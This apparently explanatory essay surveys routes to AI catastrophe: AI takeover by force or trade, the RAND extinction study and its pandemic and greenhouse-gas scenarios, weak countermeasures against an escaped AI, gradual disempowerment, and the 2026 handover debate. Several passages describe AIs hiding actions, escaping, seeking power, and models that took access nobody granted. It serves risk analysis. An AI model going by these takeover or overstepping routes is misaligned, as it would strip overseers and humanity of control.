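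But AIs that owned half the world's assets might not be able to keep them, because governments can tax companies, break them up or nationalise them. If the AIs used force to stop people from taking the assets back, they would be overpowering humanity after all, only later and with far greater resources. The peaceful route avoids force altogether only if something else stops people from reclaiming what they have sold, such as a gradual loss of their economic and political leverage.

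An AI that used force would have some advantages that a human enemy lacks. Carlsmith notes that it wouldn't catch diseases, could keep backup copies of itself, and might have no obvious location for people to retaliate against. But the world's infrastructure suits humans, and an AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still be weaker than a large human organisation with good technology, including AI systems that do what people want. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, so it would be hard to build one in secret. Developers might also train a system not to harm people directly but fail to remove its tendency to seek power in other ways. Such a system couldn't overpower anyone by violence, but it could still gain influence through trade.

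A fight might also end without a winner. If an AI controlled weapons that would make further conflict extremely destructive, people might agree to share power with it. Carlsmith doubts such an arrangement would last, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to want more power. But while it lasts, people haven't been permanently disempowered and may be able to use the time to improve their position.

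### The RAND study

Extinction is the hardest catastrophe for an AI to cause. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon on whether AI could cause it. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

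They examined three methods.

Nuclear war ranked as the least threatening. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. People are too numerous and scattered to target them all, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Engineered pandemics were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

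The third method was to heat the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, since people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases are far more powerful and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study called this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

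Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- an objective to cause it;
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

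### Are all four requirements necessary?

The fourth requirement, survival without people, is necessary for some methods and probably not for others. In the pandemic scenario, the AI has to keep operating after society collapses because it must find and kill the survivors. The study's list of minimum capabilities for the heating scenario, as The Sociable reports it, doesn't include this requirement. This makes sense, because once the AI had released enough gas, the planet would keep heating even if the AI stopped working.

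An AI that expects to need people has a strong reason to keep them alive. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that human workers run the electricity grid and that AI chips last only about five to seven years. Making replacements depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and held only by experienced engineers. An AI that killed everybody before learning to do this work would probably destroy itself too. If it practised first, people might notice, because a semiconductor industry is much harder to hide than the AI's intentions.

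The argument that an AI wouldn't kill the people it depends on applies best to an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide, and an AI might also gamble that it could survive without people by using skills it hadn't tested. It could also stockpile chips or force a few thousand technicians to keep working. Its need for people would then delay extinction without preventing it.

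An AI could meet the second requirement without force. The study considers ways AI could bring about nuclear war, including a government deliberately giving AI a role in its decisions about nuclear weapons. A company could similarly put an AI in charge of its chemical plants. In both cases, people would have given the AI authority over a dangerous physical system, so it wouldn't need to defeat any guards.

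The objective is the most restrictive requirement. An AI that wanted only to remove people as a threat would probably stop short of extinction, unless it had some further reason to continue or its other activities killed the rest. Once it had destroyed every army and government, a fishing village on a remote island would pose no danger to it.

### Control first, extinction later

Critics replied that the study had made extinction look too hard by asking how an AI could kill everyone directly. People who seize power by force show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and they seldom kill the whole population. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, around 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered within about a day. An AI that won control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method. It wouldn't need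 to hide its chemical plants from people who had no power to close them, and it could spend centuries looking for survivors.

This is a convincing objection to the claim that an AI catastrophe always requires concealment. It also makes overpowering humanity more important, because most of the difficulty then lies in winning control. The Dutch example makes winning control look easier than it was. By the time of the bombing, a German army had already invaded the country and killed about two thousand Dutch soldiers. German control also lasted only five years, because other countries kept fighting. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to leave nobody able to reverse its victory.

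The critics also objected that a superintelligent AI wouldn't be limited to the three methods that human researchers had thought of. That is true, and it is a reason to be less confident in the study's conclusion. But nobody can check how well an unknown method would work, so we can't use the objection to estimate how likely extinction is.

Vermeer's later paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), gives some idea of how well people could fight back. It examines three drastic responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone against an AI that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world.

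The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Ordinary buildings might protect much of the equipment inside them, while damage to power grids could cripple people's own defences. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

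The second response, shutting down the internet, would be very difficult because the network has many alternative routes, and would severely disrupt services people rely on. The third is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system, but these remain speculative and could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention matters most.

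He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. The local measures would be much more useful against an AI that hadn't escaped, so an AI that escapes has a much better chance of overpowering humanity.

### Extinction that nobody intended

Vermeer writes that "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident." Those scenarios are nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet, which are not the only ways people could die out. According to the study, nobody could unintentionally make enough heat-trapping gas for the heating scenario, because they would have to hide the production from human observers. This assumes that the observers could stop it. If people had already lost that ability, an AI would not need to hide, and dangerous pollution might be only a by-product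 of its factories.

Greenblatt thinks industrial growth of this kind is the most likely cause of extinction after an AI takeover. If AIs had effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive, they might expand their industry until it boiled the oceans or destroyed the living world for energy and materials. They could cause extinction this way without aiming to, so they wouldn't need to deceive anyone about such an aim. They would still need machines that could work without people, at least by the time most people were dead.

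Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs take over, in Redwood Research notes that he describes as low-effort and very speculative. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of this, AIs that want to kill people for another 4, and the takeover itself for about 5. He expects about half of all people to die on average.

His estimate isn't higher because sparing people would cost the AIs very little. He thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might then be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight preference at about 85%, and the chance that it would fail to protect people anyway at about 20%:

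0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%.

AIs' slight preference for keeping people alive might not save them if the AIs are very impatient, make mistakes, or are racing each other so hard that any AI that stopped to protect people would lose a substantial share of the resources. In such a race, people could die out even if every AI involved preferred them to live.

The 85% figure is little more than a guess. One reader who accepted the general argument put the chance that AIs would care about people even slightly at 10–15% at most. If we use 15% in the same calculation, the chance that a slight preference would save people falls from about 70% to 12%.

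All these estimates are for a takeover in which AIs seize effectively all power. Greenblatt excludes power that AIs pay for in deals they largely keep, so his figures don't cover deaths after the peaceful rise that Carlsmith describes.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, argues that explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people as a mere side effect unless something has first disempowered them completely and almost instantly, because they would notice that the AIs' factories were killing them and fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with much less chance of an outcome in between.

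Levin is probably right that people would resist if they could. An AI could cause human extinction without wanting everybody dead, but something would still have to make resistance fail. A sudden, overwhelming defeat would make it fail. A slower loss of power might too, if by the time the danger became obvious people had already given up control of the factories, weapons and electricity they would need to fight back.

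## Gradual handover of human functions to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose the means to fight back without being defeated in a conflict. Companies, governments and private individuals replace human workers and decision-makers with AI, one function at a time, because the AI is better or cheaper. Human influence shrinks a little with each replacement, until people can no longer change the direction of their society.

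A gradual handover doesn't require concealment, escape or overpowering humanity. The AI systems don't need to hide anything, because they do the work people bought them for, or to escape, because they run where somebody chose to put them. They don't need to overpower humanity because there is no struggle for control. In Christiano's 2021 story, the machines still had to blind the cameras at the end, whereas in a gradual handover the cameras could keep working.

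### Why institutions serve people

A café owner makes coffee for a stranger because the stranger can pay, and the stranger can usually pay because somebody needs their work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, a share that has stayed fairly steady for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The economy therefore needs people both to make things and to buy them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two things that keep institutions working in people's interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is institutions' dependence on human work, which means they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative even when nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence probably has more effect than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

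Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and they may refuse to shoot their neighbours. The need for skilled workers gave autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan a reason to invest in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens. They can do without much tax from them, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

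These examples are suggestive evidence, not proof, that institutions would abandon people they no longer needed. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil. Rich countries also support many pensioners who will never work again. But those countries still need most of their citizens, and no government has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people.

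AI could remove the need for people if it replaced them in most kinds of work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. An AI that can also decide that leaves the person much less work to move on to.

An employer would have several reasons to replace human workers with AI. AI can work all night, and a company that needs another thousand workers can copy it. Employers must also meet minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions for human workers, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. Even the expectation of automation can speed it up. If students stop training as translators because they expect AI to do the job, employers will have fewer good human translators to choose from.

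Some people doubt that AI will replace people on this scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* traces the debate about superintelligent machines to 1990s science fiction and calls it a "scandal" that this dream still shapes discussion. That is a fair complaint about stories in which machines suddenly become godlike, but it is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument assumes only that AI keeps improving until it can compete with people at most kinds of work, and it fails if AI stalls well before then.

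### Losing a strike nobody called

Suppose that 60% of a country's output would stop if people withdrew their labour, and that this share falls by a fifth each year as AI takes over more work. After ten years it would be

60% × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 6.4%.

Now suppose people want a reform that would cost the country's rulers 10% of output. The rulers do better by agreeing as long as a strike would cost them more than that. After eight years, a strike would stop about 10.1% of output, so people could still narrowly win. After nine years, it would stop only 8.1%, and the rulers would do better to endure the strike. The point of no return for this reform falls between those two years, although nothing dramatic happens in either. People could still win a reform that cost 5% until the eleventh year, so they lose the power to demand large changes sooner than small ones.

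People might not feel poorer. If total wages are proportional to the same falling share of output, they still rise as long as the economy grows by more than 25% a year. With 30% annual growth, wages would be about 48% higher after ten years, even though a strike would have lost almost nine-tenths of its force. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be comfortable but have a shrinking share of economic influence. With 10% annual growth, wages would fall by about 72% over the same period, and people would need some other income.

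In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop making things that only humans want. Disempowerment could lead to extinction, but only if people first lost the political power to keep enough land and food.

The strike example probably makes the decline look too smooth. The 60% figure comes from labour's share of income, which measures how much workers earn, not how much would stop without them. If every American stopped work tomorrow, almost everything would stop. Ten years later, people might do only 6% of the work, but if that included keeping the power stations running, a strike could still shut down the country. Workers' leverage might therefore stay high until AI could do the last essential jobs, and then collapse. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages follow a similar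 pattern, rising for a while and then collapsing before automation is complete.

A sudden collapse is worse in that people get less warning, but it also means they may keep a lot of power for longer than the amount of work they do suggests.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

People who lost their economic power might still have their votes. They could elect a government that taxes AI companies and pays everybody a generous income. This would solve the problem of money, but it would make people dependent on the government's payments. The government would get its revenue from the AI companies and would no longer need its citizens' taxes.

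Kulveit and colleagues use the term "shifting the burden" for what happens when the economy no longer supports people by itself and they depend on the state to keep doing so. The state's own reasons for supporting them weaken at the same time. AI could replace many of the officials who might object to an unjust policy and many of the soldiers who might refuse to enforce it. It could also help the police predict and prevent protests.

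The third institution they discuss is culture, in a broad sense that includes beliefs, art and the media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them. This limits how much harm they can do, because an ideology that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it. If AI systems create and pass on a large share of ideas, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers.

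An early example of AI spreading a cultural pattern is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading, so this case is very different from a culture that doesn't need people.

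When people lose influence over one institution, they can also lose it over another. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly use their profits to lobby against rules that keep people in their jobs, which could increase their profits and let them lobby more.

But influence can also work in people's favour. Governments eventually restricted tobacco, and a democracy that still works well could use the same powers to protect human workers. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why one institution might fail to rescue another, but they don't show that it would. That depends on whether people use the working institution before it weakens too.

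Gradual handover also depends on the actions of many people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents contributing and no single defining event. A developer could not prevent it by fixing every fault in its own model, so much of the work of managing the risk has to come after developers release their systems, in how society uses them and whether people can still make a living.

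### Earlier versions

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a similar process in which no one has to seize control. He argued that machine learning is good at pursuing goals people can measure. For instance, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than the number of actual crimes, because people can train a system on the reports. As such systems take over more of the world's decisions, society becomes extremely good at improving the figures, and the figures gradually stop reflecting what people care about.

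In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario in which companies automate their management. The more automated companies make decisions faster and prefer to deal with each other. Soon, automated companies in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need. Critch calls this network a "production web". It can operate without human workers or customers, and it eventually uses up resources that humans need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The companies' boards are worried, but by the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the web too much to stop it.

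Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, on top of other risks from AI. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and few people would give such a high figure.

### Would loyal AI keep serving its owners?

Critics of the production web asked why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. If every company's AI pursued what its owners wanted, it would automate the factories, trade with other automated companies, make as much money as possible and give that money to the shareholders. Because the shareholders need to eat, it would put as much effort into growing food as into building factories if food became scarce. If the board asked whether the company was heading for disaster, the AI would tell them.

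Companies that spend money on humans grow more slowly than companies that reinvest everything, but whether competition prevents such spending depends on how much they spend. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 20% a year, while a second pays out 1% of its profits to people and grows by 19.8%. After 30 years, the second company is about 95% as big as the first. If it paid out a quarter of its profits and grew by 15%, it would be about 28% as big.

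Keeping humans alive might cost a very rich economy much less than 1% of its output, so the critics are right that competition alone needn't starve anyone in the long run. Critch is mainly concerned about the early years, when human needs still take up a large part of the economy and a small advantage can decide which companies survive. He also thinks the boards would give up oversight as well as money. Regular meetings at which the AI checks its plans with the board slow the company down, so each board tells its AI to check less often. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but a board that was the only one to keep them would put its company at a disadvantage.

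The critics reply that an AI that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is misaligned, so better alignment would solve the problem. Whether the gradual route involves misalignment matters less for the takeover chain than the fact that the owners in Critch's story loosened their own control, and no AI had to deceive or defeat them.

An AI that reliably told the truth would make his ending much less likely. A handful of governments have authority over the biggest AI companies, and they have regulated companies for much less than the threat of extinction. If their own AI advisers told them that everybody in the country would die, they would have an excellent reason to make an agreement with their rivals. This argument is strong against gradual extinction but weaker against gradual disempowerment, because a president who heard that her grandchildren would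 be comfortable but have little say in anything might put the problem off until after the next election.

### Owners, voters and AI representatives

AI that serves shareholders also doesn't help people who have no shares. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a future in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy so much that it breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome) and says AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. In the bad case, a few people could keep complete control of their machines while almost everyone else lost their influence. If that loss were permanent, it would count as disempowerment even though humans were still in charge.

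The owners might not stay in charge either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't protect people's power when technology is changing quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, who built better businesses. But the aristocrats had no perfectly loyal servants to build such businesses for them. Owners with well-aligned AI would be in a much stronger position.

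Voters have a legal claim that doesn't depend on their work or wealth, but they can keep the vote and still lose the ability to use it effectively. Politicians may ask an AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. If the resulting laws are too complicated for people to understand, voters can replace the politicians but may not know what to ask the new ones to change.

AI could also help with this. *Building Political Superintelligence* argues that people could use AI to reinvent how they govern themselves, but accepts that they might end up with a "techno-leviathan". Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, which would represent individual people and could keep up with other AI systems. For example, a delegate might read a 4,000-page bill overnight and tell a nurse that one of its provisions would close her hospital.

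A good AI representative can help people understand their situation, but it can't give them leverage. Even an excellent lawyer can't get much for a client who has nothing to offer and no court to appeal to. In the strike example, people warned in the third year could still stop about 31% of output, and they could use that power to demand lasting legal protections. The same warning in the tenth year would be much less useful. The case for optimism therefore depends on people having trustworthy AI representatives while they still have leverage, and acting on what those representatives tell them.

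### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that people would resist a gradual handover. He criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In his view, they include feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, and sometimes reject a technology because they feel someone is forcing it on them. He expects major conflict over AI, after which its development might change direction or even reverse.

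Some opposition has already begun. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, only 14% were comfortable with having one nearby, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. These objections were to data centres and their effect on bills, so the survey doesn't show whether people would refuse an AI accountant that charged half as much as a human one. But it does suggest that the spread of AI through society will meet some opposition.

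Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "Not necessarily", because a rule that keeps humans in their jobs also gives up some of AI's benefits. The larger those benefits are, the harder companies will try to get around the rule. A country that obeys it may also fall behind one that doesn't, so they expect limits on AI's influence to work mainly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

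Serious opposition would also change which steps this route to catastrophe requires. If millions of people tried and failed to take back control of the economy, something must have defeated them. Even if that was a government with automated police rather than an AI acting for itself, the catastrophe would have involved a struggle for control.

### Chosen and forced handovers

People might hand functions over to AI because they want to or because they would fall behind their rivals if they didn't. Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to let AI run their government. If neither does, each gets a score of 8. If both do, each gets 5, because they have given up control and neither has gained a lead. If only one does, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each country scores higher by handing over control, regardless of what its rival does, so both do it and get 5, although both would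 have got 8 if neither had.

Now suppose that, after careful thought, both populations would rather live under an AI government, so each gets 12 if both hand over. The two countries do the same thing as before, but this time they are glad they did.

One way to tell a forced handover from a chosen one is to ask whether the countries would sign an enforceable agreement to stop. Both would sign immediately if the handover were forced, since stopping would raise their score from 5 to 8, but neither would if it were chosen. Counting the ministries that use AI wouldn't reveal this difference. Critch's boards fit the forced case, because each wishes all the others would slow down.

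People can also delegate a decision without giving it up permanently. A patient who lets an AI plan her treatment hasn't permanently lost control if she can change her mind next week. A handover causes disempowerment only if people can't reverse it. Some people might knowingly choose an irreversible handover, and whether the result would be a catastrophe is a question about values. But they would need to understand that the choice was permanent, and a gradual handover may happen without anyone ever asking them to make it.

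### The argument at Anthropic

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should willingly hand over authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if AI proves better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing may be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which people should presumably use if they are safer than human drivers.

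Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. This would be a chosen handover, since a hospital might want an AI that outperforms its doctors even if no other hospital had one. The same month, he said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. That handover would be forced, because the reason for it would disappear if the adversaries agreed not to build the weapons. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

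Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro reports that he accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

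The distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable, and it answers the charge that he wants an AI ruler. It protects less against the route Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI takes over driving, drug design, programming and thousands of other tasks without anyone deciding to let it govern. At Anthropic, Claude was already writing over 90% of the codebase by September, The Straits Times reports, though people still decide what the company builds.

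Amodei does accept that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI if they threaten severe job losses, or if AI is building more powerful AI without enough human supervision. These limits are much better suited to preventing a gradual handover than a promise never to install an AI government, provided companies and countries can keep to them while they compete.

Amodei's rivals said they also wanted people to stay in control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei complains in Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that such people "repeat slogans" without changing their products. A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative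 to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds Dario Amodei's reply disavowing handover consistent with his other public statements, but thinks that most AI companies know handover is unwanted and have no better plan. He quotes an OpenAI employee who says it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goal. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts that Amodei means what he says, citing his writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

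### Resignation

Many people in the industry seem neither to favour a handover nor to plan to stop one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, uses the term "silent consensus" for the expectation that AI will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a lecture that people share this expectation because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urges people to reject the idea, and published the lecture as an essay in November.

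In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that someone who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that being ruled by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he couldn't see any other option once superintelligence existed. He considered it much better than everyone dying. She asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into this.

Her acquaintance's case looks more like a forced handover than a chosen one, because he would prefer something else and might well sign an agreement to get it. But no particular rival is forcing him. He expects a handover whatever he does, and if enough of his colleagues expect the same, they may help to bring it about. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. A belief that nobody can stop a handover could work similarly, by persuading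 the people best placed to prevent one that trying is pointless.

But unlike the bank's customers, these people can talk to each other before they act. If most of them would prefer to stop, saying so publicly makes it easier for others to believe an agreement is possible. The November quarrel may have helped a little. It was partly about commercial advantage, but it ended with the heads of two leading AI companies on record opposing a handover that many people in their industry had thought inevitable.

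## Are misalignment, power-seeking and failed correction necessary?

A gradual handover needs no concealment, escape or fight, and in some versions every AI does what its owner asked. So a catastrophe may also be possible with other conditions in place of misalignment, power-seeking and failed correction. In the takeover chain, a misaligned AI seeks power because power helps with its aims, and it succeeds because people don't correct it in time.

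### A machine that doesn't resist

Carlsmith thinks power-seeking separates the catastrophes he worries about from ordinary accidents. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread and can't outwit the people cleaning it up. A misaligned AI that doesn't seek power likewise can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't try to stop people from taking that power away. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

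Whether the harm stays limited depends on how much power the AI starts with. Suppose a government gives an AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and training has left the AI slightly too willing to recommend a launch. The AI could cause tens of millions of deaths without trying to gain influence, so mass casualties don't require power-seeking. Carlsmith could accept this, because he is mainly concerned with permanent disempowerment, which happens only if people never manage to correct the problem.

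People may protect an AI from correction even if the AI doesn't resist. In Carlsmith's example, an electricity system wrongly supplies only one of two towns. A factory in the favoured town could go to court to keep the repair engineers out. The electricity company could deny that there was a fault. If the other town lay across a border, soldiers might guard the control room. The engineers would then face intelligent opponents with money and weapons, even though the AI did nothing to protect itself.

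People who defend a harmful AI system are less dependable than a power-seeking AI, because they usually stop once the harm reaches them. A company may defend a system that poisons a distant river, but its directors have no reason to defend one that is about to kill them. Human defenders are therefore a weak substitute for power-seeking in a route to extinction. They are a stronger substitute in a route to disempowerment, because a few owners could stay rich and influential while everybody else lost all say. Those owners would have a reason to defend the system for as long as they lived, and the catastrophe would be partly a seizure of power by humans.

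How much this matters depends on how common power-seeking turns out to be. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment*, much as Thorstad does, that an AI might not pursue power at any cost just because power helps with many goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic, but reply that people may constantly replace AIs and frustrate their goals, and that such hostile conditions would make dangerous power-seeking more likely. Even if Svarc is right, his argument doesn't cover systems whose owners, rather than the AI, seek power, or an AI whose developers deliberately gave it the aim of gaining power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini raise the latter possibility in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk.

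Current models may also be misaligned without seeking much power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go badly, describes them as having "bounded misalignment". A model may exploit a loophole in its instructions or, to finish its task, break a rule anyone would have expected it to keep, but it doesn't secretly pursue a long-term goal unrelated to the task. People can use such AIs to monitor each other, because the monitor and the system it watches have no shared plan to protect. The essay still warns that bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful as people use AI for higher-stakes work, such as designing its successors.

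The boundary isn't sharp, though. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were mostly looking for test answers, which fits the description, but they also took access nobody had given them.

### When every system is loyal

People can cause a catastrophe with an AI that does exactly what its user wants, such as one that helps a terrorist with a pathogen when asked. The essay sorts very bad outcomes into five overlapping families: misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. Only loss of control involves misalignment by definition.

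A case is harder to classify when nobody means any harm and each AI serves its own user, but the combined effect is still harmful. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by Critch, who described the production web, discusses processes that don't depend much on which agents carry out which parts, such as wars and economies. For example, if a general resigns, another takes over and the war continues.

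In Christiano's 2021 story, machines make everything look good until people have lost control. He says every machine in it is misaligned, because each does things that it could easily tell its operators wouldn't want. The machines that build the sensor networks leave weaknesses in them for attackers to use. The watchdogs frighten or comfort people, depending on what people asked for, whereas an aligned watchdog would explain the danger as well as it could. He therefore doesn't count the story as a case of machines that were trying to help but got in each other's way.

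One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the catastrophe would still happen if every AI were honest and loyal to its user. In Christiano's story it probably wouldn't, because people would get a truthful warning in time to act on it.

Now suppose that ten fishing companies share a stretch of sea, and each has a perfectly loyal AI adviser. An extra boat earns its owner 5 but depletes the stock of fish, which costs each of the ten companies 2. A company that launches one gains

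5 − 2 = 3,

whatever the others do. If all ten launch one, each ends up with

5 − (10 × 2) = −15.

Every adviser correctly tells its company that it will do better with another boat, so replacing the advisers with even more loyal ones would not help. Good advisers would also recommend a quota, and might negotiate one faster than people could, so aligned AI should make many of these problems easier to solve. But a quota works only if somebody can enforce it, and there may be nobody who can enforce an agreement between hostile countries.

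In the essay's example of a hot mess, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres, so computing power runs short and companies save it for their richest clients. Terrorists use AI in an attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme, the two countries race, and eventually one of them believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Misalignment plays a small part. One or two of the secret models act in the outside world without permission, which shows the public how powerful they are and adds to the fear, but the two countries could reach the same point without this happening.

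The essay guesses that if things go very badly, a hot mess is the most likely form. This is an informal judgement, and the essay expects things to go well more often than not. A hot mess is still a believable account of an AI catastrophe in which no AI's aims contribute much, and the First World War is a fair precedent for a disaster on a scale that no party intended.

It is clearer to keep "misalignment" for faults in a system's own aims and to call such a war an AI catastrophe of another kind. On that definition, misalignment is necessary for the takeover chain but not for AI catastrophe in general. Someone could instead say that the systems were collectively misaligned with humanity, even though none was misaligned with its user. Misalignment would then be necessary for almost every AI catastrophe, but only because the word would mean little more than a bad result. This broader definition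 would also suggest the wrong remedy. The fishing companies need an enforceable quota, because making their advisers more honest would not change the incentive to overfish.

### Don't know, can't act, won't act

In every route so far, people fail to correct the problem. They may not know about it, may be unable to act on it, or may know and be able to act but not do so.

Concealment, faults that no test reveals, and safety research that only looks good all keep people from knowing about the danger. Escape and overpowering leave people unable to act, as does an accident that is over in minutes, because nobody has time to respond. Competition, profit and fear of blame can make people unwilling to act, as with the manager who follows advice she thinks is probably bad. In a gradual handover, people are usually unwilling to act at first and unable to by the end. Resignation is a little harder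 to classify, because people could act but don't try, wrongly believing they can't.

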